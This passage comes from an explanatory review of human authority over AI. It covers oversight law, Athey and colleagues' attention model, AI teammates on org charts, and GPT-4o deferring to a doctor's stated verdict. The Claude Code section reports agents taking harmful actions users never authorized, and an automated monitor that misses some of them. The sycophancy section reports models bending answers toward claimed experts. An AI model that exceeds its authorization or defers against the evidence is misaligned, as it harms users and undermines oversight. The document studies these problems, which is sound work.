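3. If the worker has the final say, being informed also lets them replace the AI's choice with their own favorite. The gain is (1 − *E*β)*b*, where β is the share of *b* that the AI's choice would have given them anyway.
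4. Both gains shrink as *E* rises, so the worker makes less effort. Having the final say slows the decline, but hardly at all if the worker is happy with the AI's choices.

The table shows an example that uses Athey and colleagues' simplest assumption about the cost of effort. In it, the worker and the firm want nearly the same thing (α and β are both 0.9). The table gives the firm's result as a share of the best possible result.

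| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Chance that the worker is informed, if the worker decides | Firm's result | Chance that the worker is informed, if the AI decides | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 40% | 64% | 0.72 | 60% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 46% | 0.74 | 40% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 28% | 0.83 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 19% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.99 | 0% | 1.00 |

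An AI that succeeds 40% of the time leaves this firm worse off than having no AI, because the worker's drop in effort outweighs what the AI contributes. The AI has to succeed about 90% of the time for the firm to do as well as it did without AI. The example exaggerates the loss because it assumes that a worker without AI always finds the answer. Who has the final say makes almost no difference to the firm in this example because the worker and the firm agree so closely.

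Athey and colleagues offer no data, but the radiologists' growing acceptance of the blood-clot program's findings would fit their model. It would also fit radiologists who checked just as carefully and learned that the AI was usually right. The main version of the model understates the risk of inattention because its AI either finds the right answer or offers nothing, so it never makes a confident mistake that a tired worker might approve.

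### Should a designer hold the AI back?

If better AI makes people less attentive, a firm may not want the best AI available. Athey and colleagues distinguish four designs:

- With replacement AI, the AI decides and the firm makes it as good as possible. This suits an AI that is already close to perfect.
- With augmentation AI, the person decides and the firm also improves the AI. This suits people who share the firm's goals and whose effort doesn't drop much as the AI improves.
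- With unreliable AI, the AI decides, but the firm keeps it less reliable than it could be so that people stay alert.
- With antagonistic AI, the person decides and the AI recommends options the person dislikes, so that they work harder to find an alternative.

Stanford's account of the model shows how antagonistic AI could go wrong in hiring. Suppose managers prefer applicants who resemble them, and the firm introduces an AI without that bias. The managers now have a reason to read every application carefully, but they use what they learn to argue for the applicants they already favored. If the firm lets the AI overrule them, their bias loses its effect, but they also lose their motivation to read carefully.

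Deliberately weakening an AI would also be hard to defend to a patient whose tumor it missed. A more acceptable lesson from the model is that a designer can't assume a person will pay attention just because they have the final say. The designer has to measure how carefully people check the AI, and measure it again when the AI improves.

### When a score is already the decision

The difference between formal and real authority came up in a European legal case about credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorizes or that the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions,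 the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

A company might hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made a similar argument. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of information from SCHUFA, she asked the agency about her data. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

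The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it itself counts as the decision.

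The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks that information. Regulators have since applied the ruling. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without that person's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

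In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court based its ruling on the score's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority, so a token signature is a poor defense. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a human decision takes a case outside Article 22 only if it involves real reflection and is not "merely apparent".

It is less clear how to prove that someone has really reflected on a decision. A loan officer who studies every file and agrees with an accurate score would produce the same record as one who accepts the score without looking at the file. Lenders could therefore be tempted to show their independence by occasionally overriding the score. According to the veto formula, this would lower accuracy unless the staff could tell which scores were wrong.

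### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, an EU law from 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by picking a face out of a crowd, two qualified people must in most cases confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

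Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

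European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines and by October had published only one standard, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for showing that human oversight of their system is effective.

Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are able to do. It does less to motivate them to scrutinize a system that is nearly always right, which is the problem in Athey and colleagues' model. The rule on remote identification goes further by adding a second checker, but that person may also check less carefully if they rely on the first.

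### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that most people can't provide the oversight the policies expect, since they follow wrong advice and overrule right advice. He also found that the policies legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of those who bought or built the algorithm.

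Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify why one is appropriate at all and present evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

One answer to Green is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe other roles, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A judge who rarely departs from a risk score may still owe the defendant a hearing. A low correction rate is therefore weaker evidence that oversight is useless, but this doesn't help an agency that justified the person's presence by promising to catch errors.

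Others think oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say the overseer needs power over the system's effects, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes assuming that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and adding safeguards such as collective decisions and a duty to give reasons.

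These replies defend a better kind of oversight than the policies Green examined, but they do little to weaken his evidence about ordinary overseers. His demand for evidence is also practical, because an organization can plant known errors and count how many its overseers catch.

### AI agents that ask for permission

Anthropic has tested this with Claude Code, its widely used AI agent that writes and runs software. Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, so the user had formal authority over nearly every step. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests.

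Most requests are safe, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are inattentive. To find out whether they are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them which behavior it was studying. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through.

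Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Athey and colleagues' model could explain this drop if the testers were gradually learning that the requests were harmless. Fatigue would also explain it, but the remedy would then be fewer requests instead of a less reliable agent.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also benefits commercially from an agent that interrupts less. Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety system, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

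Anthropic responded by moving most of these approvals from the user to an automated check called auto mode. It introduced auto mode in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also has an automatic review mode.

In auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project. Unless a narrow rule already allows them, other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the user has to approve actions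 again.

The classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. A request to "clean up" proposed changes, for example, doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite a project's history. Users can judge what they meant better than any classifier can, and Anthropic still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

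Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. In *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, Ru (2026) distinguishes carrying out a step from governing the work, which means setting its goals and standards and deciding when to stop. A user who approves the plan and leaves decisions about individual commands to a classifier can still govern the work. The rejection rates show that users intervene more often when asked about something larger and less frequent, but they don't show that users judge plans well.

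### Control as something people value

People may want control even when it doesn't improve decisions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had participants forecast students' test scores using either their own judgment or an imperfect statistical model. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

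In another experiment, it made little difference whether people could adjust the forecasts by ten, five or only two points. They seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. Their forecasts also became more accurate because they now used the algorithm, which forecast better than they did. Having a little formal authority therefore led them to give the algorithm more real authority. They were also more satisfied with the process and more willing to use the algorithm again.

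McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied control over an AI partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs prepare and deliver soup. The AI had learned to respond to settings that encouraged or discouraged putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes. On each of two kitchen layouts, the 116 participants each played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings were hidden. They then picked a partner for a final round.

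In all five kitchens, participants chose the controllable partner most of the time, according to a statistical model that accounted for scores. At equal scores, they also rated it as more effective and more enjoyable than the partner with fixed visible settings. Control raised the effectiveness rating by about as much as one and a half extra dishes would have. It did not make the partner seem more predictable. Participants reacted more strongly to how well a partner followed its settings when they had chosen those settings themselves.

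Participants often didn't use their control to get the best score, even though they earned a bonus for each dish. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behavior and discourage the other, although other settings did as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people were choosing a partner whose next move they could anticipate. Another possible explanation is that participants didn't know which settings worked best after only a few rounds.

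Neither experiment shows that people with more control decide better. Dietvorst et al. found that forecasts improved because people relied more on the algorithm, and the Overcooked players rated a partner as more effective even when the score was no higher. Designers therefore can't find out whether users catch errors by asking them whether they feel in control.

Feeling in control still has some value, especially when the person in control also bears the result. Aghion and Tirole similarly conclude that firms should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the worker and little to the boss, such as what to wear. Players who direct their own kitchen partner lose at most a few dishes by doing so. A loan officer's satisfaction at being able to adjust a score matters much less to the applicant, who needs the decision to be right.

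## Does the AI's rank change how people treat its work?

People with the final say over an AI's work still have to decide how closely to check it, and the AI's rank can influence that decision. Rank can come from the label people give the AI, such as tool, colleague or supervisor. It can also come from perceived expertise, which is how much people think the AI knows and can differ from how much it does know. A third source is the AI's place in an organization, for example if it has a job description, appears on the organization chart or gives staff their instructions.

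An AI's title, its control over work and its perceived expertise can vary separately. A company can call its software a teammate without changing anyone's job, and a scheduling program can direct a whole warehouse without anyone considering it an expert. To isolate the effect of rank, researchers usually give people identical advice or documents and vary only the description of the source.

### Changing only the description

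Some experiments found "algorithm aversion", in which people followed advice from a human more than advice from an algorithm, and others found the reverse, "algorithm appreciation". Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed that these experiments had introduced their advisers differently. The human was often a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person" in the experiments where people preferred human advice, but was usually just another participant in those where people preferred the algorithm.

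Hou and Jung then produced both results themselves. Online workers answered questions with a number from 0 to 100, such as how many green triangles a picture contained, or how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. They then saw an adviser's suggestion and could revise their answer. A computer generated every suggestion by moving the person's own answer up or down by six to nine points, whoever the adviser was supposed to be. Hou and Jung measured how far people moved toward the suggestion, from 0% if they ignored it to 100% if they adopted it.

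| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | An online worker who had outscored most earlier participants | A group of experts in art education and creativity |
| Algorithm | A named AI system that had outscored most earlier participants | An algorithm that combined several online workers' answers |
| Movement toward the human | 45% | **58%** |
| Movement toward the algorithm | **57%** | 45% |

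In Experiment 1 the two advisers had the same track record, yet people moved further toward the AI. They also rated it higher on "expert power", meaning influence that comes from seeming to know more. In Experiment 2 people rated the human experts higher on expert power. According to a statistical analysis, the expert power ratings accounted for the whole difference in influence in both experiments. People also rated the more influential adviser higher on the power that comes with a position, but those ratings did not fully account for the difference.

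The art experts had more influence even on questions about line lengths and triangles, which have little to do with art. Their advantage was clearer there than on the creative questions, although a more robust test did not confirm this difference. People apparently didn't limit the experts' authority to their field. A language model that answers in the persona of a radiologist could similarly gain influence on questions outside radiology.

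Hou and Jung recruited 120 people for each experiment but could use the answers of only 47 in the first and 36 in the second, because many failed an attention check or moved the slider erratically. They had set these exclusion rules in advance. The suggestions contained no real information, so following them was neither a good nor a bad decision. The experiments therefore measured how much the suggestions influenced people, but they can't show whether a higher-ranking AI leads to more overreliance.

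### An AI employee on the organization chart

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied whether rank affects how well people find errors. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In 31% of cases, the company's leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% of the managers said their company listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. Large companies did this more often.

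An "AI employee" in this sense is an agent with a standing role, though it may use the same technology as an AI tool. The researchers describe an imaginary one that handles a company's invoices. It matches each invoice to an order, drafts a memo about any discrepancy and schedules routine payments, but a human manager has to sign off before the company pays.

About a week after the survey, the managers received five documents with built-in errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told each manager one of three stories, chosen at random, about who had drafted the documents: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to the manager, or a human employee called Alex who also reported to the manager. The documents were identical in all three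 groups. Of the 857 managers who took part in this second stage, 813 passed an attention check and were included in the analysis.

Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no significant difference to how well they reviewed the documents, how often they asked for another review or whom they held accountable. But it did make a difference among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their org charts. The table shows these managers' results. The figures in the last two columns are the AI tool group's average plus the estimated effect of each story.

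| Managers with AI agents on the company chart | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for another review, at a possible cost | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility the manager took | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility the manager gave the AI | 19% | 27% | about 0% |

The review score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. It fell by about 7 points, or 16%. Managers caught fewer errors and also flagged more correct text, so they seem to have read less carefully. If they had only become more reluctant to flag text, their flags would probably have been more accurate.

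Their requests for another review are harder to interpret. Almost everyone asked for a review when it was free, so the researchers added a bonus and a penalty. Managers who requested a review earned the bonus if they had caught less than half of the errors and paid the penalty if they had caught more. Most of the additional requests seem to have been sensible, because managers who reviewed the AI employee's work were more likely to make the choice that matched their performance. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes the managers as "kicking it down the road", but they may also have recognized that they had done a poor job. The study didn't include the second review, so it can't show whether another reader would have caught what the manager missed.

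### Why a box on the chart might matter

Wiles compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to blame Steve. She also told HCAMag that managers tend to assume their organization wouldn't give them a bad AI employee.

Employees can lose a bonus or their job over a mistake, which gives them a reason to be careful and their manager a way to respond. An AI can't be punished like this. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would give the AI a poor performance review, but that the fault still lay with the technology, not a human. The researchers use the term "accountability wedge" for cases where people assign responsibility to the AI but the organization can enforce it only on humans. The manager keeps the formal authority to approve the document, while some of the real authority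 passes to ALEX-3.

The chart may matter because it makes the label believable. Managers at a company without AI employees probably treat being told that ALEX-3 is a direct report as part of a game, while managers at a company that has them may apply habits they have learned at work.

This result is tentative for several reasons. If the share of managers with AI agents on their charts was the same in the experiment as in the survey, each of the three groups contained only about 60 of them. According to Heil's blog post *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), comparing companies with and without AI on their charts was not the main subgroup comparison the researchers had registered in advance. The difference between these companies in how managers assigned responsibility met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. Companies also choose whether to put AI on their charts, so those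 that do may differ in other ways. The researchers checked company size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and found that none of these reproduced the pattern.

The three stories differed in more than the label. Managers may have checked the AI tool more carefully because they had "recently started using" it, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. But familiarity alone can't explain the result, because the human employee had also been on the team for six months and managers didn't check his work less carefully than the tool's.

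### How the subgroup disappeared from the news

Boston Consulting Group, which employs three of the study's authors, summarized the study in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The summary reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but omits that this applied only to companies with AI agents on their org charts. IA Magazine's *Why AI Belongs on Your Org Chart, Not in Your Tech Stack* repeated the 18% figure without that restriction.

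*Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) also presents the effect as general. It adds that people who reviewed the AI employee's work were more worried about being replaced, but the March 2026 version of the study found no significant effect of the label on job insecurity. *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) and *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* (Krass) are more careful and explain that the label made little difference overall.

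The study's numbers have hardly changed. The drop was still about 16% in the July 2026 version, according to HCAMag. Heil, who wrote in November about a version with a new subtitle, gives 17% and unchanged figures for further reviews and accountability. The 18% might come from a different measure, the share of errors caught, which fell from 37% to about 30% (a relative drop of 19%).

The study gives little reason to worry about the word "teammate" at companies that have never put an AI agent on their organization chart, but companies that already have such agents have more reason to act. Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person accountable for each agent and setting minimum standards for reviews, though they didn't test whether either measure restores careful checking.

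### When people take more of the blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this. Its four studies had 1,801 participants in total. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank; the team had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI, and the story left open which of them had caused the mistake. Participants then rated how responsible the person was on a scale from 0 to 100.

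In the first study, people who imagined themselves in the team gave themselves 48 points when their partner was an AI and 41 when it was a human. The gaps in the other three studies ranged from 9 to 14 points. The effect appeared whether participants judged themselves or someone else, and for both a minor filing error and serious harm.

The researchers think people take the blame because they see an AI as less autonomous. Someone else sets the AI's goals and limits, so the human partner seems to be the one who could have questioned the decision. In the study that measured perceived autonomy, those ratings helped explain the effect. The results didn't support two other explanations, that people took the blame because they felt the AI threatened their self-worth or because they thought it had less of a mind. The researchers published their data but didn't register the studies in advance, and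 all four studies used a similar story about bank loans.

The results may differ because Nyilasy and colleagues used vignettes, short stories that participants imagine themselves in. Participants could accept blame for an imaginary loan without consequence, whereas the managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts had to find real errors under time pressure. Vignettes can therefore show what people think they are responsible for, but not how carefully they would check the work. The use of vignettes doesn't explain why the two groups assigned responsibility differently, because the managers also assigned it in a questionnaire.

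The comparisons were different too. The bank studies compared an AI partner with a human partner, but the main result about ALEX-3 compares an AI employee with an AI tool. The figures that Wiles and colleagues report also allow a rough comparison between the AI employee and the human one:

- In companies without AI agents on their charts, managers took about 7 points more responsibility for the AI employee's drafts than for the human employee's. This matches the first bank study, although the difference could be due to chance.
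- In companies with AI agents on their charts, they took about 15 points less.

Both results could therefore be right. People may usually feel more responsible when they work with an AI, but less responsible once their company has given the AI a formal job. The autonomy explanation would fit this, because an AI with its own tasks and permission to act may no longer seem like a tool that someone else controls. Neither study tested this. Researchers could test it directly by varying how much freedom the AI has, giving people real drafts with planted errors, and asking who is responsible before and after the errors are revealed.

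Another difference is that the managers supervised ALEX-3, while the participants in the bank studies worked alongside the AI. A supervisor can treat a subordinate's draft as somebody else's work, which is harder for a partner in a joint decision.

### What coworkers make of an AI teammate

In these experiments, people learned the AI's rank from a sentence or two. In real teams, people may not accept the rank a designer chooses. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that a large technology company placed in more than 20 of its teams for five months. The agent had its own account, took part in group chats and could act without being asked, for example by filing a software bug or scheduling a meeting. Its developers instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate instead of a tool.

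The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams. These users had no ready category for the agent, and each worked out separately what it was, how it should behave toward them and where it stood in the organization. Many thought the agent should gradually earn the freedom to act rather than have it from the start. The agent also had trouble following the unwritten rules of teamwork, which a human colleague would pick up.

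New human employees go through something similar, but their colleagues know roughly what rank they have. Two members of the same team could hold different views of the agent's rank, and one might check its work carefully while the other assumed it had been checked. The study didn't measure errors, so this remains a possibility. Some of the authors had developed the agent, but a separate group of researchers at the company designed and analyzed the interviews.

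Researchers also use the word "teammate" for very different arrangements. Qadri and colleagues cite a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. In nearly half of them, the AI was an assistant that acted only when told to. Results from such experiments may not apply to an agent that starts work on its own.

### When the AI gives the orders

An AI can also rank above people, as a supervisor that assigns or evaluates their work. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people. Participants were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in an experiment with real financial incentives. They attributed less of a mind to the AI, which partly explained their resistance. People who tend to comply without objecting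 reacted differently from others.

People's lower regard for the AI was useful here because it made them more willing to refuse unethical orders. The same attitude could lead them to ignore a correct safety instruction. The experiments tested only unethical orders, so they can't show how people respond to an AI supervisor's ordinary instructions.

Workers also push back when bots have authority over them, according to a study in *MIS Quarterly* described in *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026). Jason Thatcher, who co-authored the study, says that human experts find it uncomfortable when software can suddenly approve or reject their work.

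People find it harder to resist an AI that is built into the way their workplace runs. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) draws on interviews with people whose work an AI system coordinated. The system made compliance the default and made it harder to deviate. Workers could previously ask a human manager questions or negotiate an exception, but the AI replaced many of these conversations. Managers valued the system because they could see how one person's deviation disrupted everyone else's work, while workers mostly saw its effect on their own tasks.

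This suggests that people can obey an AI without respecting it. Participants in an experiment can refuse an AI supervisor and go home, but workers who refuse may have to justify the decision to a manager who sees only the disruption. A high compliance rate in such a workplace is therefore weak evidence that workers think the AI is right, and they may have noticed errors that they didn't report.

### Outnumbered by machines

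Advisers can gain influence from being in a group as well as from their rank. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer et al., 2018) repeated this test with small humanoid robots. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to a group of robots, while children aged seven to nine conformed to the robots.

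Unlike language models, the robots of 2018 couldn't argue for their answers. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song and colleagues (2024) had people discuss social issues with one AI agent or several. The conversation's content was the same in both cases, but people who talked to several agents felt more pressure and moved further toward the agents' opinion.

If the agents run on the same model, their agreement adds little evidence. Someone who treats three such agents as three independent colleagues makes the same mistake as the radiologists who counted evidence from one X-ray twice. A designer could reduce this risk by showing a single answer or by telling users when several agents share a model. The experiment asked for opinions on questions with no correct answer, so it remains unclear how often groups of agents would persuade people to abandon a correct answer.

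### Users who place the AI above themselves

Users sometimes give the AI a high rank on their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to look for several patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, including "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a definitive authority. In mild cases users treated Claude as a mentor, and in severe ones as a parent or a divine authority.

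Severe cases occurred in well under one conversation in a thousand, but with more than a billion people using AI, even that share can amount to many conversations. Stronger authority projection was also associated with a higher risk that users would give up their own judgment, for instance by letting the AI decide what to believe or do. The conversations can't show whether one causes the other, since a crisis might lead someone both to look up to the AI and to stop trusting themselves. They also come from one company's chatbot, and a classifier can misclassify role-play as real deference.

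*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp et al., 2025) offers a way to judge when such a hierarchy is appropriate. Human relationships have rules about who may direct whom. A boss may give an employee orders but not the other way around, and a teacher may correct a student. The paper examines which of these rules should carry over when an AI takes on a similar role, since it differs from a human in ways that affect whether it can fill that role. A human mentor, for example, can take responsibility for bad advice. An AI tutor may reasonably correct a student's algebra, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide whether the student should leave a partner or quit a job.

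## Does an AI defer to people it is told are experts?

A person's rank can change what an AI answers. Prompts to language models often include someone's opinion and that person's position. For example, a doctor who asks for a second opinion may mention her own diagnosis. If the model leans toward her view because she is a doctor, its answer partly repeats her own opinion, and she may mistake that for independent support.

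### A doctor's verdict on 100 radiology reports

Chappidi and colleagues tested this by turning some of their archetypes into prompts for GPT-4o. They used Stanford Hospital reports on chest CT scans of patients whose doctors suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. To get difficult cases, they removed every report containing the letters "embol", since those reports often state the answer. They then drew 50 reports from patients with a clot and 50 from patients without one.

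In the second-opinion prompts, GPT-4o read that a doctor had judged the report either positive or negative. The doctor was fictional and gave the same verdict on all 100 reports, so half of the verdicts were wrong. Other prompts included no verdict, or one attributed to an AI model. The table converts the published rates into numbers of reports.

| Verdict in the prompt | Clots GPT-4o found (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) |
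|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 1 |
| A doctor found no clot | 40 | 0 |
| A doctor found a clot | 45 | 1 |
| An AI model found no clot | 44 | 7 |
| An AI model found a clot | 47 | 2 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity, the share of real clots it found, was 0.80 when it was told the doctor had found no clot and 0.90 when it was told the doctor had found one. Six verdicts differed between the two prompts. After the doctor's "no", GPT-4o missed five more clots and raised one fewer false alarm. All six differences were in the direction of the doctor's verdict, which would be unlikely if that verdict had no effect (p = 0.031).

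Most of the effect came from the doctor's "no". Compared with the prompt that gave no verdict, the "no" made GPT-4o miss four more clots and raise one fewer false alarm, while the doctor's "yes" helped it find only one more clot. The difference between the "no" and no verdict narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0625).

Deference also makes the model's agreement less informative. Without a doctor's verdict, GPT-4o answered "negative" for 12% of patients with a clot and 98% of those without, so a negative answer divides the odds of a clot by about eight. When told that the doctor had said "no", it answered "negative" for 20% and 100% of these groups, so the same answer divides the odds by only five. A doctor who treated the answer as independent of their own would therefore be too reassured, though these figures are rough because they rest on few reports.

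The paper's table of agreement rates appears to have two rows swapped. It lists GPT-4o's agreement as 0.46 when the doctor's verdict was "negative" and 0.60 when it was "positive". But GPT-4o answered "negative" on 60 reports after a "negative" verdict (10 missed clots and 50 patients without a clot) and "positive" on 46 after a "positive" verdict (45 clots and one false alarm). The rates should therefore be 0.60 for "negative" and 0.46 for "positive", which also fits the paper's description of the result. Most of the agreement with "negative" isn't deference, since GPT-4o answered "negative" on 55 reports when it was given no verdict.

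The test also doesn't isolate the effect of rank. The doctor prompts asked whether the report contained evidence of a clot, while the AI prompts asked whether the AI's prediction was accurate. GPT-4o called 49 of the AI's 100 predictions accurate whether they were all positive or all negative, so it showed no sign of deferring to the AI. GPT-4o may give a doctor's opinion more weight than an AI's, but being asked to check a prediction may also make it more critical. To measure the effect of rank, researchers have to keep the question the same and change only the description of the person.

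### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's excessive tendency to go along with its user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image, for instance by presenting themselves as an expert; the model shifts toward it; and the shift compromises accuracy or independent reasoning, or prevents a needed correction. Accepting a good argument or using a warm tone is therefore not sycophancy.

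*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, which changes the model's judgment, from social sycophancy, such as too much praise, which may not. Substantive sycophancy matters more in a second opinion because it changes the diagnosis.

The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval. After a model learns to predict text, they train it further, partly toward answers that people prefer, often using a second model that predicts those preferences. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and such preference models gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with the user. This training can therefore reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

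*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that this explains only part of the behavior. The study tested 13 versions of small open models, ranging from base models that have only learned to predict text to finished chatbots. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a claim that one of the options was right.

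They measured how far a claim moved a model as well as whether its answer changed. Their measure, the "push", compares how strongly the model favors its own answer over the suggested one before and after the claim:

push = log(odds before the claim) − log(odds after the claim)

Suppose a claim divides a model's odds in favor of its own answer over the suggested one by ten. A model that favored its own answer by 5 to 1 now favors the suggested answer by 2 to 1 and switches. A model that favored its own answer by 50 to 1 still favors it by 5 to 1. The claim changes both models' odds by the same factor, but only the first model changes its answer, so a confident model can look less sycophantic than it is.

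In every base model, a claim attributed to a professor already influenced the answer more than one attributed to an unreliable source. Models apparently learn to rank sources from human text, before anyone rates their answers. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often than its base model, even on answers held equally firmly. When the objection named another answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firm answers about as often as shaky ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, because a model that weighed the objection as evidence should have kept its firm answers more often.

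Models' deference also doesn't seem to depend on whether the user will see the answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. User approval could still be the original cause of the deference, because a habit learned in training can persist even when the user won't see the answer.

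### Named experts and users who claim expertise

A third person's rank can have a large effect on an AI's answers. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models exam questions in medicine, law and mathematics. A one-line hint after each question attributed an answer, such as B, to a person of a certain rank. In medicine, the ranks went from first-year student to board-certified physician.

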